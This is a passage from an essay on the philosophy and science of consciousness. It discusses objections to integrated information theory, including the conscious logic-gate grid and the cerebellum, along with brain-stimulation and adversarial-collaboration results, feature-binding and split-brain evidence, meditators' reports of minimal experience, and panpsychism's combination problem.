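The disputed step is the third, which Chalmers calls a speculative inference from the second. Anyone who is sure that the grid feels nothing will conclude that the listed properties leave something out. Chalmers suggests that the missing property might be availability to a subject. The rest of the brain can use the information in the visual system, but nothing uses the information in the grid. He had also treated availability for controlling behaviour as central in his argument about the thermostat. By that standard, a thermostat is a better candidate for experience than a grid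 of a billion gates, because the thermostat's state turns on the heater.

(Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, a consciousness researcher, rejects the conscious grid for a different reason, which is that a grid is nothing more than its separate cells.)

Aaronson's second response was that a rope also has visible structure. You see some of its points to the left of others and some between others. They also have a natural order from one end to the other, which the points on a wall lack. If the structure you see in a wall supports the idea that a grid of gates is conscious, the structure you see in a rope should support the same idea about a row of gates. Yet IIT seemed to imply that the row feels nothing, because its Φ stays tiny. This made the theory's panpsychism seem arbitrary and selective to Aaronson.

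This was a good objection in 2014, but the theory has changed. Haun and Tononi's main example is a row, and Grasso and colleagues say that a one-dimensional grid gives rise to a one-dimensional space. Mayeux's ring is a row with its ends joined, and he proved that under version 4.0 it is a complex with a very large Φ. The theory no longer seems to favour two-dimensional grids over rows, but only because it now implies that some circuits even simpler than the grid are conscious. Haun and Tononi did not calculate Φ to check whether their row would be conscious as a whole, because they were interested in the quality of experience and not its quantity.

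### Boiling water and electric kettles

Tononi also argued that common sense is a bad way to judge theories, since it once led people to believe that the Sun goes around the Earth. Aaronson replied by imagining a new definition of temperature, and a thermometer built to measure it, by which boiling water is colder than ice. We would reject the thermometer, because boiling water and ice are among the examples from which we learn what "hot" and "cold" mean. Physicists' current definition of temperature, based on the motion of molecules, is surprising but still agrees with those examples. Similarly, Aaronson thinks we know what "conscious" means partly because we count an awake person as conscious and a rock or a wall as not conscious. He concluded that a theory by which a grid is conscious must be about some other property, which he proposed calling "IIT consciousness".

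Chalmers doubts that "consciousness" gets its meaning from standard examples, as "chair" gets its meaning from the things people call chairs. People who disagree about whether Jesus was divine may mean the same thing by "divine", even though he is a standard example for those who believe it. Chalmers thinks "consciousness" gets its meaning from each person's acquaintance with their own experience. If so, the belief that walls feel nothing is a belief about the world rather than part of the word's meaning, and it could be as wrong as the belief that the Earth is flat.

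Another commenter, Adam McKenty, made a similar point with a different story about heat. Suppose you could only ever feel heat in one electric kettle. You would notice that it gets hot when it is plugged in and switched on, and that it then gives off steam. You might reasonably conclude that a frying pan could never be hot, because it has no plug or switch. Our situation with consciousness is similar, since each of us can observe it directly in only one case.

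Aaronson agreed with McKenty's point, but said that his clear cases concern "apparent consciousness", meaning intelligent behaviour that should lead a reasonable person to infer consciousness. This concedes a lot, because Tononi never said that the grid behaves intelligently, and so the grid does not conflict with the clear cases if they are only about apparent consciousness. Aaronson later gave a better version of his view. He accepted Chalmers's description of the Pretty-Hard Problem, which asks which systems really are conscious, and in what ways. But he maintained that a theory that goes badly wrong on the clear cases faces a severe hurdle, because we have little else to judge it by. On this version, the grid is evidence against IIT, but sufficiently good evidence from elsewhere could outweigh it.

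### The cerebellum

Tononi prefers evidence from the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cerebral cortex. Yet surgeons can remove it with little effect on consciousness, while removing the cortex would end consciousness. According to IIT, this is because the cerebellum's basic modules have no sideways connections to one another and so cannot integrate much information.

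Aaronson asked how Tononi knows that the cerebellum is unconscious, since it might have rich experiences that the rest of the brain cannot report. Tononi would presumably dismiss this as implausible, but he had just told Aaronson not to dismiss the grid's consciousness on such grounds, which Aaronson found ironic. Aaronson added that he would be a million times more willing to believe in a conscious cerebellum than in a conscious grid, because scientists might one day discover some hidden intelligence in a cerebellum. He argued that if IIT gets credit for implying that the cerebellum is unconscious, it should lose credit for implying that the grid is conscious.

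One of his readers pointed out that Tononi's claim was narrower. We know from patients' reports that the cerebellum contributes little to *their* consciousness, and IIT is supposed to say which parts of a brain belong to the person's conscious system. IIT can be tested on this even if the cerebellum has experiences of its own. This point seems right, and it answers the charge of inconsistency. On Barrett and colleagues' reading of IIT, even the cerebellum would contain many minimal experiences.

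But the narrower claim doesn't support IIT's conclusion about the grid, because it concerns only where the boundaries of a conscious system lie in a person we already know to be conscious. Aaronson rightly replied that the cerebellum can support IIT's general claims only if we take its absence from our own consciousness as a sign that the cerebellum itself isn't conscious. Griffith suggested two replies on Tononi's behalf, both appealing to IIT's axioms, but Aaronson answered that the evidence was supposed to test those axioms.

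### Sending a pulse through the brain

The most useful measurement to come out of IIT is the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers hold a magnetic coil to a person's head, send a brief pulse into the cortex and record the electrical response through electrodes on the scalp. As Barrett and colleagues summarise, the response in deep sleep and under anaesthesia stays near where the pulse hit and looks much the same at every electrode, while in people who are awake it spreads further and differs from place to place. PCI measures how varied the response is, roughly by how hard the recording is to compress. It is also high during dreams, as Grasso and colleagues note, so it follows experience rather than behaviour.

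Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index in 2016 on 150 people, some healthy and some brain-injured, who could say, either at the time or after waking up, whether they had been conscious during the measurement. A single threshold separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error, but the researchers had chosen it to fit this group, which makes the result less impressive. They then used the same threshold on 81 patients who could not communicate. It classed as conscious 36 of the 38 patients in a minimally conscious state and 9 of the 43 in a vegetative state, who showed no outward signs of awareness. Those nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, and the researchers could not confirm this by asking them.

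This is valuable medicine and a success for the ideas that led to it. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to imagine that anyone would have developed PCI without some version of IIT. But other theories would also lead us to expect a varied response that spreads across the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory, for instance, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and a brain that can do this should give a widespread response to a pulse.

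PCI is also only a proxy for Φ, although some researchers have related the two in small systems of logic gates, using an earlier version of Φ. Barrett and colleagues report that other proxies for Φ often change in opposite directions when researchers vary a single setting in a simple model. Pautz cites an objection by Jacobo Sitt and colleagues that PCI is not directly related to Φ, and says one could therefore question whether there is yet any reason to believe IIT or its conclusion about grids. This doubt goes too far if it means that PCI provides no support for the general idea behind IIT, but it seems right about grids, since every brain in these studies had many features besides integration that could contribute to consciousness.

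### A contest between theories

Scientists have also tested IIT directly against the workspace theory. In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what each theory predicts, and other researchers carry it out. The Cogitate Consortium published the results of one such collaboration in *Nature* in 2025. Its 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for between half a second and one and a half seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients who already had them for medical reasons, electrodes inside the skull.

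IIT's supporters expected the back of the cortex to matter most, because they think its grid-like connections make it highly integrated. They made three main predictions:

- Activity at the back of the cortex should reveal what a person is seeing, without help from the front.
- This activity should last as long as the image does.
- Areas at the back of the cortex should stay synchronised with one another for the same length of time.

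The results broadly supported the first two predictions. The third failed because the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation. The consortium regarded this as a serious challenge to IIT, since according to the theory, connections within this network produce the experience. The workspace theory also did badly. It predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but this mostly did not occur, and the front of the brain carried less information about what people saw than the theory requires.

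We can learn little about a grid of logic gates from either the successes or the failure. Nobody calculated Φ, and the predictions depended on further assumptions about how the cortex works. A defender of IIT could attribute the missing synchronisation to one of these assumptions, and a critic could attribute the successes to them. The images were also all easy to see, so the experiment compared conscious experiences with one another, not with unconscious processing. It could help us find which parts of the brain hold the contents of experience, but it could not show what makes a system conscious.

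### Is it pseudoscience?

In September 2023, after early results from this collaboration had attracted much press coverage, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They complained that the media had presented it as a leading and well-tested theory when many of its main claims were untestable. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023), a post on a personal blog, notes that the letter disappointed some researchers outside the IIT camp, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth. The blogger did not admire IIT either, and the grid of inactive gates was one of his reasons.

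The dispute continued in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. The critics, writing as "IIT-Concerned", argued again that the theory is unscientific. Tononi and his collaborators replied that the quarrel was between two ways of studying consciousness, one starting from experience and the other from what brains do. Seth and Alex Gomez-Marin argued for moving beyond such labels.

"Pseudoscience" seems the wrong word for IIT, since its supporters publicly agreed to a test and the theory failed part of it. They have agreed to more tests. Grasso and colleagues describe a prediction about people who have lost part of their vision through damage to the visual cortex. If IIT is right, the damage should warp the space around the hole in the visual field, as if someone had sewn the edges together, rather than simply leave a hole. The INTREPID collaboration, which is also comparing silent neurons with disabled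 ones, was still testing this prediction in August 2026. Grasso and colleagues say it would count against IIT if changes in the structure of the brain did not change experience when activity and behaviour stayed comparable. The work on silent neurons matters most for the grid, because if those neurons turned out to contribute nothing, there would be little reason to think that a grid with every gate off feels anything.

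The critics have a stronger case when they discuss the grid itself. A grid cannot report an experience, and it would behave the same whether or not it had one. One of Aaronson's readers asked whether Tononi would rather see someone destroy a grid or a living human cerebellum. Another answered that the grid could feel only space and could not suffer, so its destruction need not matter. The first then asked what difference it would make if the grid were conscious. Its being conscious seems to make no difference to anything we could observe, and perhaps none to how we should treat it. The grid might still be conscious, but our only reason to believe so could be that it follows from a theory we accept on other grounds.

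### Weak and strong IIT

Chalmers thinks such grounds could exist. Like Pautz, he is open to accepting a theory's strange implications if it fits what we know about human experience and is simpler than its rivals. He adds that we are nowhere near this point, because nobody can measure the complete state of a brain, work out what experience IIT predicts and compare it with the person's actual experience. Grasso and colleagues hope to reach that point by starting with space, time and objects and then extending the account to colours and pains. They describe their work on colours and pains as a proof of concept.

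Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong from weak IIT. *Strong IIT* is the claim that every experience in the universe is identical to a structure that the theory's formulas describe. *Weak IIT* is the search for measurable features of brains, such as a mixture of integration and variety, that help to explain differences in experience in particular experimental settings. The PCI results support weak IIT and fit strong IIT no better, but only strong IIT implies that the grid is conscious.

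A supporter of strong IIT could reply that weak IIT is just a timid version of the same theory, and that scientists do not usually restrict a law to the places where they have tested it. We believe gravity works in galaxies nobody has visited. But physicists can observe how those galaxies move, and they have a definite law to apply to them. For IIT, several laws fit the evidence. Integration may be sufficient for experience by itself, or it may produce experience only in a system that uses the integrated information, as Chalmers suggested. Human brains satisfy both conditions, so experiments on them have not distinguished between the two, and the grid satisfies only the first.

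Even in people, integration and experience may be less closely linked than they seem. Chalmers asks us to imagine someone who looks at a scene while listening to unrelated music through headphones. We could infer almost nothing about what she hears from what she sees, and the brain systems for sight and hearing might share very little information. He has not done the calculation, and he notes that the two systems can still affect each other. But if their integration is as low as it seems, she could be highly conscious with quite a low Φ, and a high Φ would not even be necessary.

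## People whose experience is less bound

Chalmers's listener doesn't connect her music with anything in the scene, but she still experiences the sight and the sound together. Brain damage, surgery and meditation can change how experience fits together far more than headphones do, so they may show how much binding a person can lose and still experience something. That amount may differ between feature binding, which joins features such as colour and shape into one object, and phenomenal unity, in which someone experiences several qualities together.

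### Colours on the wrong letters

If one part of the brain registers colours and another registers shapes, something has to match each colour to its shape. Treisman (2014), a psychologist, recalls asking her children to find a red X on a page of red Ts and green Xs. It took them much longer than finding a blue letter or an O on the same background. She came to think that attention moves from place to place and joins whatever features it finds in each. If so, people who are attending to something else should sometimes join the wrong features. Someone looking at a green X and a red O might see a red X, an error that Treisman called an illusory conjunction.

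Treisman and Hilary Schmidt published a test of this prediction in 1982. They briefly flashed three coloured letters in a row, with a black digit at each end. Participants had to report the digits first, which kept their attention off the letters, and then report any coloured letters they had seen. On about a third of trials they reported a letter in the colour of one of the other letters. Some of these errors were presumably ordinary mistakes about a colour or shape, so the experimenters subtracted the rate at which participants reported colours or shapes that were not in the display. That left illusory conjunctions on about a quarter of trials.

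Treisman was convinced that these were real illusions because about half the participants said at some point that they had seen coloured digits, although the experimenters had correctly told them that the digits would always be black. When she tried the experiment herself, she told Schmidt after a few trials that it wasn't working because she could see the letters quite clearly. Schmidt laughed and told her that she had already mismatched several of them.

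*Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes another of their experiments, in which participants looked for a target such as a red N. Some displays had the right colour and the right shape on different letters, for example a green N and a red X. Others had an N but nothing red. Prinzmetal ran a similar test with circles, some of which contained a vertical or a horizontal line, and asked whether any circle contained a plus sign. In both experiments, people more often reported seeing a target that wasn't there when the display contained all its features.

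| Target | False reports when both features were present separately | False reports when only one was present |
|---|---|---|
| Red N | 35% | 22% |
| Plus sign | 18.5% | 6% |

Prinzmetal also found that false reports were more common when the two lines were in the same row of circles (22%) than in different rows (15%), even though the lines were in the same positions. If people had simply noticed both features and guessed from how many there were, the rows would have made no difference. Five of his twelve participants also volunteered that they sometimes saw more than one plus or more than two lines, which the displays never contained when no target was present.

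*Demystifying visual awareness*, which explains many perceptual failures by the complexity of the task, gives Treisman and Schmidt's results less weight. It points out that they adjusted the display time until the task was neither trivial nor hopeless, and argues that people working at that level of difficulty will naturally make the most obvious errors, such as giving a letter its neighbour's colour. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory Conjunctions*, found more conjunction errors than feature errors whether or not people had a second task to occupy their attention. This counts against Treisman's explanation but supports the existence of the errors. *The eye that binds* gives a reason to think that people really misperceive the letters. Its participants made more conjunction errors about the letter on the left, which they tended to report first and with more confidence. If these errors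 were guesses, they should have been more common for the letter people were less sure of.

Even if every one of these errors is a genuine illusion, someone who sees a red N that isn't there still sees a colour that belongs to a shape, because her brain has joined features, though the wrong ones. The experiments therefore show that people can have experiences without correct feature binding, but not that they can have experiences without any feature binding.

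### When looking longer does not help

Healthy people make these errors mostly when they are rushed. RM, a patient with damage to both parietal lobes, made them even when he had plenty of time. He had Bálint's syndrome, in which people have trouble seeing more than one object at a time and reaching for what they see. Stacia Friedman-Hill, Lynn Robertson and Treisman reported in 1995 that he miscombined shape with colour and with size. According to *The Interaction of Spatial and Object Pathways* (1997), he made many illusory conjunctions when shown only two coloured letters, even when he looked directly at one and had up to ten seconds to respond. *Illusory Conjunctions of Color and Motion With Shape Following Bilateral Parietal Lesions* reports that he also often saw one letter's shape with another letter's motion.

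*A world unglued* reports that RM could hardly say where things were, on the screen or relative to one another. This fits Treisman's idea that attention joins features by their location. The philosopher John Schwenkler went further and argued that RM's case shows that someone can see objects without experiencing space. *Visual Spatial Awareness Probably Requires Visual Awareness of Space* argues against this, partly because seeing objects that occupy no space seems inconceivable. RM could also recognise letters, which are arrangements of lines in space, so his trouble was probably with locating whole objects.

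Other patients with Bálint's syndrome come closer to experiencing features without joining them. *Seeing without a Scene* describes a man who could report an object's shape or its colour but not both. He could read a word but not correctly name the colour of its ink. A woman with the syndrome looked at an opaque yellow plastic pitcher and said it looked like a "pitcher of lemonade". She had noticed the shape and the colour but had not joined them in the usual way, and apparently concluded that the pitcher was clear and held a yellow liquid.

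The lemonade is another case of misplaced colour, because the yellow still belonged to something. The man who could not name the ink is better evidence of unbound colour, but he may have seen the word in some colour and been unable to report it. Losing a feature is different from failing to bind it. *Parallel Distractor Rejection as a Binding Mechanism in Search* notes that brain damage can remove colour vision or the perception of motion while sparing much of the rest. A person who sees only greys has fewer features to bind, but does not see colours detached from objects.

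Binding can also fail between the parts of a single object. In 1987, Jane Riddoch and Glyn Humphreys described a man, known as HJA, with what they called integrative agnosia after a stroke. He could make good copies of drawings he did not recognise. He described a drawing of a carrot as having a solid point at the bottom and feathery bits elsewhere, and wondered if it was some kind of brush. He found silhouettes easier than line drawings, presumably because the inner lines gave him more pieces to put together. HJA plainly had visual experiences, so a person can experience the parts of an object without experiencing them as one recognisable thing, although each part HJA saw still had a shape and a position.

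### Feelings that belong to no object

None of these patients clearly reported a colour that belonged to nothing. Treisman thought that we cannot even imagine free-floating shapes, colours or sizes. In *The Quilt of Consciousness*, Bayne calls this idea the binding constraint, meaning that perceptual features cannot enter consciousness until the brain has joined them into objects. He finds it extremely plausible for vision. He is less sure about the other senses, because nobody has settled what the "features" of a smell or a pain are, so we can't tell whether they have to be joined.

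Two of his examples suggest that the constraint does not hold for every experience. A person with free-floating anxiety does not feel it in a particular part of the body, nor is it about the body as a whole. A smell may have several features without seeming to be an object or event the way a passing car does. Bayne and Chalmers make a related point about melancholy, which does not obviously represent anything as located in space. We may always feel anxiety along with other things, such as the weight of our limbs, but this is phenomenal unity and does not make the anxiety and the limbs features of a single perceived object.

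So feature binding is probably not necessary for experience, though the best evidence for this comes from moods and smells rather than the famous experiments on vision. It is not sufficient either, as the masking experiments already suggested. People with blindsight, who deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, can apparently combine simple features there. *The Quilt of Consciousness* also mentions patients with unilateral neglect, who seem unaware of what is on their left. A word flashed on that side can still help them process a related word on the right, which requires the brain to have combined the first word's parts.

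### Cutting the corpus callosum

Phenomenal unity is harder to test, and the most discussed evidence comes from an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. From the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues tested these "split-brain" patients by flashing words and pictures to one side of the point where the patient was looking. Anything shown on the left goes first to the right hemisphere, while the left hemisphere usually controls speech. A patient who was shown the word "key" on the left would typically say he had seen nothing, but his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, could find a key by touch among objects hidden behind a screen.

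Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux later showed a patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to choose matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere seems to have known nothing about the snow and to have made up a reason for the left hand's choice. In everyday life, however, split-brain patients mostly behave like people with one mind.

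Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic picture in 2017. The two patients they tested could report whether and where a shape had appeared anywhere in the visual field, either aloud or with either hand. But the patients could not reliably compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the operation had divided the patients' perception without dividing their consciousness. Other researchers replied that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, and that one hemisphere can cue the other through small movements. The operation also leaves connections deeper in the brain intact. The results may therefore show that the two hemispheres cooperate well, rather than that they share one experience.

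In brain scans that Tyler Santander, Michael Miller and colleagues published in 2025, activity in the two hemispheres stayed coordinated when only a small fraction of the fibres, at the back of the corpus callosum, was left intact. A complete cut disrupted this coordination widely. This suggests that the hemispheres may need very few connecting fibres to work together. The finding is evidence about causal integration, and only indirectly about phenomenal unity.

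On one reading, split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, one for each hemisphere. Each stream would still be unified, because the right hemisphere would see the snow and feel the left hand in a single experience. This reading fits IIT, since cutting the connections between the hemispheres could leave the whole brain with a lower φs than either half.

Others think that the patients have a single stream. Pinto's group holds a version of this view, and Bayne has suggested elsewhere that consciousness may switch between the hemispheres. If a single experience can span both hemispheres after surgeons cut the main connection between them, phenomenal unity depends less on this connection than we might expect. It might depend on structures beneath the cortex, which the operation does not divide.

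A third possibility is partial unity. Suppose a patient feels a headache together with what they see on the left, and also together with what they see on the right, but does not see left and right together. The patient would then have overlapping experiences that share a headache. This is hard to imagine from the inside, but that may not be much evidence against it, because any attempt to imagine it probably produces a single unified experience. Partial unity would count against IIT, whose axiom of exclusion rules out overlapping conscious systems.

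On all of these readings, the patient feels several things together at any given moment. The operation might change how many unified experiences someone has or how much each one includes, but it gives us no example of experience in which nothing is unified with anything else.

### Does experience come in pieces?

If a separate process produced phenomenal unity, we might find someone in whom that process had failed. Whether there is such a process depends on how experience is built. Atomists, in Bayne's sense, think that the whole field of experience consists of parts that are conscious independently. Semir Zeki and Andreas Bartels, for example, proposed that each station of the visual system produces its own "micro-consciousness", perhaps of colour or motion, and that binding brings these together. Holists think that the parts are conscious only as parts of the whole. Bayne is a holist and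 compares experience to a quilt. We can pick out parts of an experience as we can pick out a quilt's squares, but on his view none of those parts is conscious independently.

Bayne (2007), in *Conscious States and Conscious Creatures*, points out that atomists and holists both have to explain how the brain joins colour with shape, but only atomists also have to explain how separate experiences become one, because holists think they were never separate.

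Some evidence against atomism comes from how the senses affect one another. A single flash accompanied by two beeps can look like two flashes. If someone dubs the sound "ba" onto a film of lips saying "ga", most people hear "da". The brain seems to settle these conflicts before we experience anything, which is a problem for atomists who think each sense produces its own stream of experience. An atomist could still say that the units of experience are larger and already combine several senses.

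Bayne argues mainly from brain damage. If a special mechanism tied experiences together, it should sometimes break and leave a person with loose fragments of experience, but he knows of no such syndrome. Even if split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, he compares this to splitting a coconut with an axe rather than dividing an orange into segments, because nobody thinks an ordinary experience consists of exactly two pieces. He adds that when people wake up or come round from an anaesthetic, consciousness usually returns over the whole field rather than one sense at a time.

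This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a patient could report, at most, the loose fragments of experience that had access to speech. If her experience of colour had separated from the rest, she would say that she couldn't see colours, and her doctors would conclude that she had lost colour vision. Everyone would mistake the fragment for unconscious processing. Bayne's argument still counts somewhat against atomists, who have not said much about the mechanism they need, but the absence of known cases doesn't show that there are none.

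Atomists can point out that the brain activity linked to particular experiences occurs in many different places. The visual area MT, for example, matters especially for seeing motion. Bayne replies that this explains why an experience is of motion rather than something else, but doesn't show that MT produces the experience by itself. He would not expect a slice of MT in a bottle to see movement, however much current someone ran through it. That seems likely, although nobody has tested it.

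If Bayne is right, the condition that qualities must join into one whole is a little misleading, because there is no earlier stage at which they are felt but not yet joined. His view also does not imply that the whole must contain several qualities. A quilt needs more than one square, but that may only be a limitation of the metaphor. He doubts that a person could feel only a pain in the left leg, because such a pain seems to require some sense of the body. The same may not be true of every quality.

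### The simplest experience people report

Some meditators report experiences with almost nothing in them: no thoughts, no objects and no sense of being anyone in particular. Wiese credits Jennifer Windt with the term "minimal phenomenal experience" for the simplest kind of conscious experience. The term describes what an experience is like and leaves open what anyone can observe from outside, so it has little to do with the minimally conscious state, a diagnosis for badly injured patients who show some behavioural signs of consciousness.

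The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has looked for minimal phenomenal experience in reports of "pure awareness". In 2020, he suggested that such an experience might be the brain's representation of its own wakefulness, with little or nothing else. He and Alex Gamma surveyed meditators online in five languages and published the results in 2021. Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. Participants answered 92 questions about their experiences of pure awareness by marking a point on a scale. Gamma and Metzinger sorted the questions into twelve groups, or factors, that people tended to answer in similar ways. One factor concerned time, effort and desire, and others concerned peace and silence, wakeful presence, and thoughts and feelings. The twelve factors together accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the answers.

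The twelve factors describe how answers differed between people, so even an experience with almost nothing in it could differ from others in twelve ways. Some of the questions are about things that might be missing, such as effort or thoughts. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether any participant had an experience with only one element. The factors also leave more than half of the variation unexplained.

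People's later reports of such experiences may also be inaccurate. Someone who remembers no thoughts may have had thoughts and forgotten them, and someone who describes silence or peace may be using words she learned from her teachers. The participants chose to take part, most practised regularly, and many would have known how their traditions describe pure awareness before they experienced it. Asking them during the experience would not help much, because understanding the question and thinking of an answer would presumably end it.

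The reports make it easier to believe that a person can experience far less than we usually do. But as with Chalmers's creature that feels only hot and cold, even the simplest experience might require a complete brain.

IIT gives a more direct reason to take single-element experiences seriously. Bayne considers Tononi's theory the closest to his own holism, because it makes features conscious only by including them in one integrated process. Yet under IIT 4.0 even a single unit can be conscious, although it has no other units to integrate with. Its only subset is itself, so its experience can have at most one distinction in its structure. IIT's defenders could say that this still counts as structure, since Haun and Tononi treat a spot as overlapping itself, but the unit would not have several qualities to feel together.

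Bayne and Chalmers defend, without being certain of it, the thesis that any conscious states a subject has at one time are necessarily unified. A subject with only one conscious state would satisfy this thesis trivially, so phenomenal unity could be necessary whenever someone has several experiences at once, even if not every conscious system has to achieve it. If an experience can have just one element, not all experience requires joining several qualities. Someone who thinks consciousness needs intrinsic qualities could accept this and drop the requirement that they join. A single thing with one felt quality, perhaps as small as a particle, would then be enough for a conscious system.

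## Particles with experiences of their own

No experiment suggests that a particle feels anything. The reason for thinking that one might is philosophical and concerns what physics leaves out.

### What has the structure?

Goff, in *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, starts from the idea that physics describes an electron only by what it does. The argument for panpsychism continues roughly like this:

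1. Physics describes matter only by its structure, meaning how things relate to and affect one another.
2. A structure needs something that has it. A family tree records only who is related to whom, but there could be no such relations without people.
3. So matter has an intrinsic nature that physics does not describe.
4. The only part of this nature that anyone knows directly is their own experience.
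5. The simplest hypothesis is that the rest of matter has a similar nature.

The early steps go back to Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), although Goff notes in *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness* that Russell's view there was not quite panpsychism. Galen Strawson goes further. He thinks that if experience is real and everything real is physical, then experience must be physical, and that experience could not intelligibly arise from ingredients with nothing experiential about them.

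Some philosophers reject the second step and hold that an electron is nothing more than its powers to affect other things. IIT starts from the similar assumption that a physical thing exists only if it has causes and effects. A common reply is that if everything were only a power to change other things' powers, there would never be anything to change. The dispute is old and unsettled, but it is at least reasonable to believe in intrinsic natures.

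The last step is weaker. Goff compares physics to a black-and-white picture that we have to colour in. We know the colour of one patch, the brain, and he thinks it simplest to use the same pen for the rest. But knowing the nature of one thing gives us little reason to conclude that everything else shares it. Goff can rightly reply that the alternative, an entirely unknown nature, makes the world less unified and more mysterious, but the world may be that way.

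### Twelve people and a sentence

If particles do have simple experiences, or micro-experiences, panpsychists face the combination problem, which William James raised in 1890. James imagined twelve people who are each given one word of a sentence and think hard about it. Whether they stand in a row or are packed together, nobody is thinking the whole sentence. Similarly, if a hundred feelings came together and a feeling of the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, which nobody could have deduced from the others.

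James's twelve people do not interact, whereas neurons do. But if the people talked, one of them could collect all the words and think the sentence himself. The sentence would then be in his mind, not in a group mind.

Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, turns James's point into an argument:

1. If micro-experiences make up a person's experience, then the existence of many small subjects with those experiences guarantees the existence of a further subject, the person.
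2. The existence of a group of subjects never guarantees the existence of a further subject.
3. So micro-experiences do not make up a person's experience.

James supported the second premise by denying that anything combines. He said that water is just the same hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a new position, where they affect our senses in a new way. Chalmers replies that most philosophers accept that molecules exist, so the argument needs a reason to treat minds differently.

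Goff once explained this by contrasting Lego bricks with subjects. If you stack seven bricks, you cannot coherently imagine that there is no tower. But you can easily imagine seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum, without an eighth who sees white. Goff later accepted that someone like James could coherently deny that the tower exists, and he revised the contrast. He argues that what we can conceive shows what is possible only when we fully understand what we are conceiving. The idea of a Lego brick does not reveal what plastic is, so imagining bricks without a tower shows little. But attending to a pain seems to reveal completely what it is to feel that way. If so, the seven subjects could exist without an eighth.

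Many physicalists deny that feeling a pain reveals its nature, but panpsychists can't easily agree. As Chalmers observes, many panpsychists rejected physicalism because they could conceive of a creature that was physically identical to a person but felt nothing. An opponent can similarly ask them to conceive of a creature that matches a person in every particle and every micro-experience but has no experience as a whole. Roelofs (2020) describes a related problem. If panpsychists say that our experience consists of countless tiny experiences even though it doesn't seem to, physicalists can likewise say that it is purely physical even though it doesn't seem to be.

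Chalmers thinks a full solution would also have to explain the variety and structure of experience. Physicists recognise only a few fundamental properties, which suggests that there are only a few basic qualities, yet people experience a vast range of colours, sounds and smells. The arrangement of matter in a brain also looks nothing like the arrangement of a visual field.

### Making one mind from many

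Goff's solution is that subjects form a larger subject when they stand in a relation called phenomenal bonding. The argument shows at most that the mere existence of subjects does not guarantee a further subject, and bonded subjects might still guarantee one. We have no clear idea of this relation, because introspection acquaints each of us with only one subject and physics describes only structure. So our inability to see how bonding works is weak evidence against it. This makes panpsychism defensible, but "phenomenal bonding" is so far only a name for whatever relation makes subjects combine. It also matters which things are bonded, because if being some distance apart were enough, every heap of sand would be a subject.

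William Seager has developed another view, on which the small subjects fuse and a single new subject replaces them. James's hundred feelings would become one feeling, not a hundred and one. But an electron in a brain seems to behave like any other electron, which would be surprising if it had lost its intrinsic nature. There would also have to be a law about when subjects fuse. Goff, Seager and Allen-Hermanson (2017), in *Notes to Panpsychism*, raise a problem for panpsychists who rely on unexplained laws. If such laws are acceptable, they could just as well link human experience directly to matter that feels nothing, and micro-experiences would be unnecessary.

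Luke Roelofs keeps the small subjects and argues that subjects can share experiences. If part of you feels something, you feel it too, much as you touch a wall when your hand does. The larger subject has the original hundred feelings and needs no extra one. Goff and colleagues mention experience sharing as a possible solution to the problem of adding subjects. Sharing makes large subjects less mysterious, but it does not explain their unity. Two strangers could together count as a subject that has one's toothache and hears the other's music, even if there were nothing it is like to have both experiences at once. To rule this out, Roelofs needs a further relation that unifies experiences, which would be much like Goff's bonding.

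Cosmopsychists take the universe to be the one basic subject. This spares them from explaining how subjects combine, but they must explain how one subject divides into many. If the universe felt everything, it would feel both your puzzlement over a crossword and somebody else's knowledge of the answer. You are puzzled only because you lack that knowledge, so it is hard to see how your puzzlement could be part of an experience that includes it. In the simplest version of the view, each of us is identical to the universe. Chalmers objects, in a passage that Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019) reprints, that there would then seem to be only one subject, and that we would all have the same experiences.

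### Felt or unfelt

All four replies concern qualities that something already feels. If the basic qualities are felt, a lone particle has experience, and joining particles can only make a larger subject with a richer experience. In that case, binding may be necessary for people and bats, but it is not part of the minimum that consciousness requires.

The alternative is that nobody feels the basic qualities until those qualities join. Chalmers calls such properties protophenomenal, and he allowed that a thermostat might have only these. This option avoids having to add small subjects together, because there are none. But binding now has to create experience from things that have none, which Strawson found unintelligible. Chalmers is less pessimistic, and suggests that experience may be hard to derive from physics only because physics is purely structural, which protophenomenal properties are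 not. He still considers it a serious challenge to explain how non-experiences could make up an experience.

Sam Coleman's *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* defends a view of this kind, panqualityism, on which redness can exist without anyone feeling it. Chalmers objects that we can conceive of "awareness zombies", creatures that have all the qualities but no awareness of them. Coleman argues that this does not refute panqualityism, but the view still needs an account of what makes an unfelt quality felt. One possibility is that the rest of the brain gains access to it. In that case, a function would turn the quality into an experience, and a functionalist could ask what the quality contributes. Coleman could answer that it contributes the redness. That may be right, but the function would then have the role that binding was supposed to have.

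### Pearce and the quantum brain

The philosopher David Pearce accepts that the basic qualities are felt but still gives binding the central role. His *Non-Materialist Physicalism* proposes that experience is the intrinsic nature of the fields that physicists describe. Pearce counts only bound experiences as minds. He calls most things, including rocks, plants and the population of the United States, "mind-dust" because they contain tiny experiences but no single subject that has them all.

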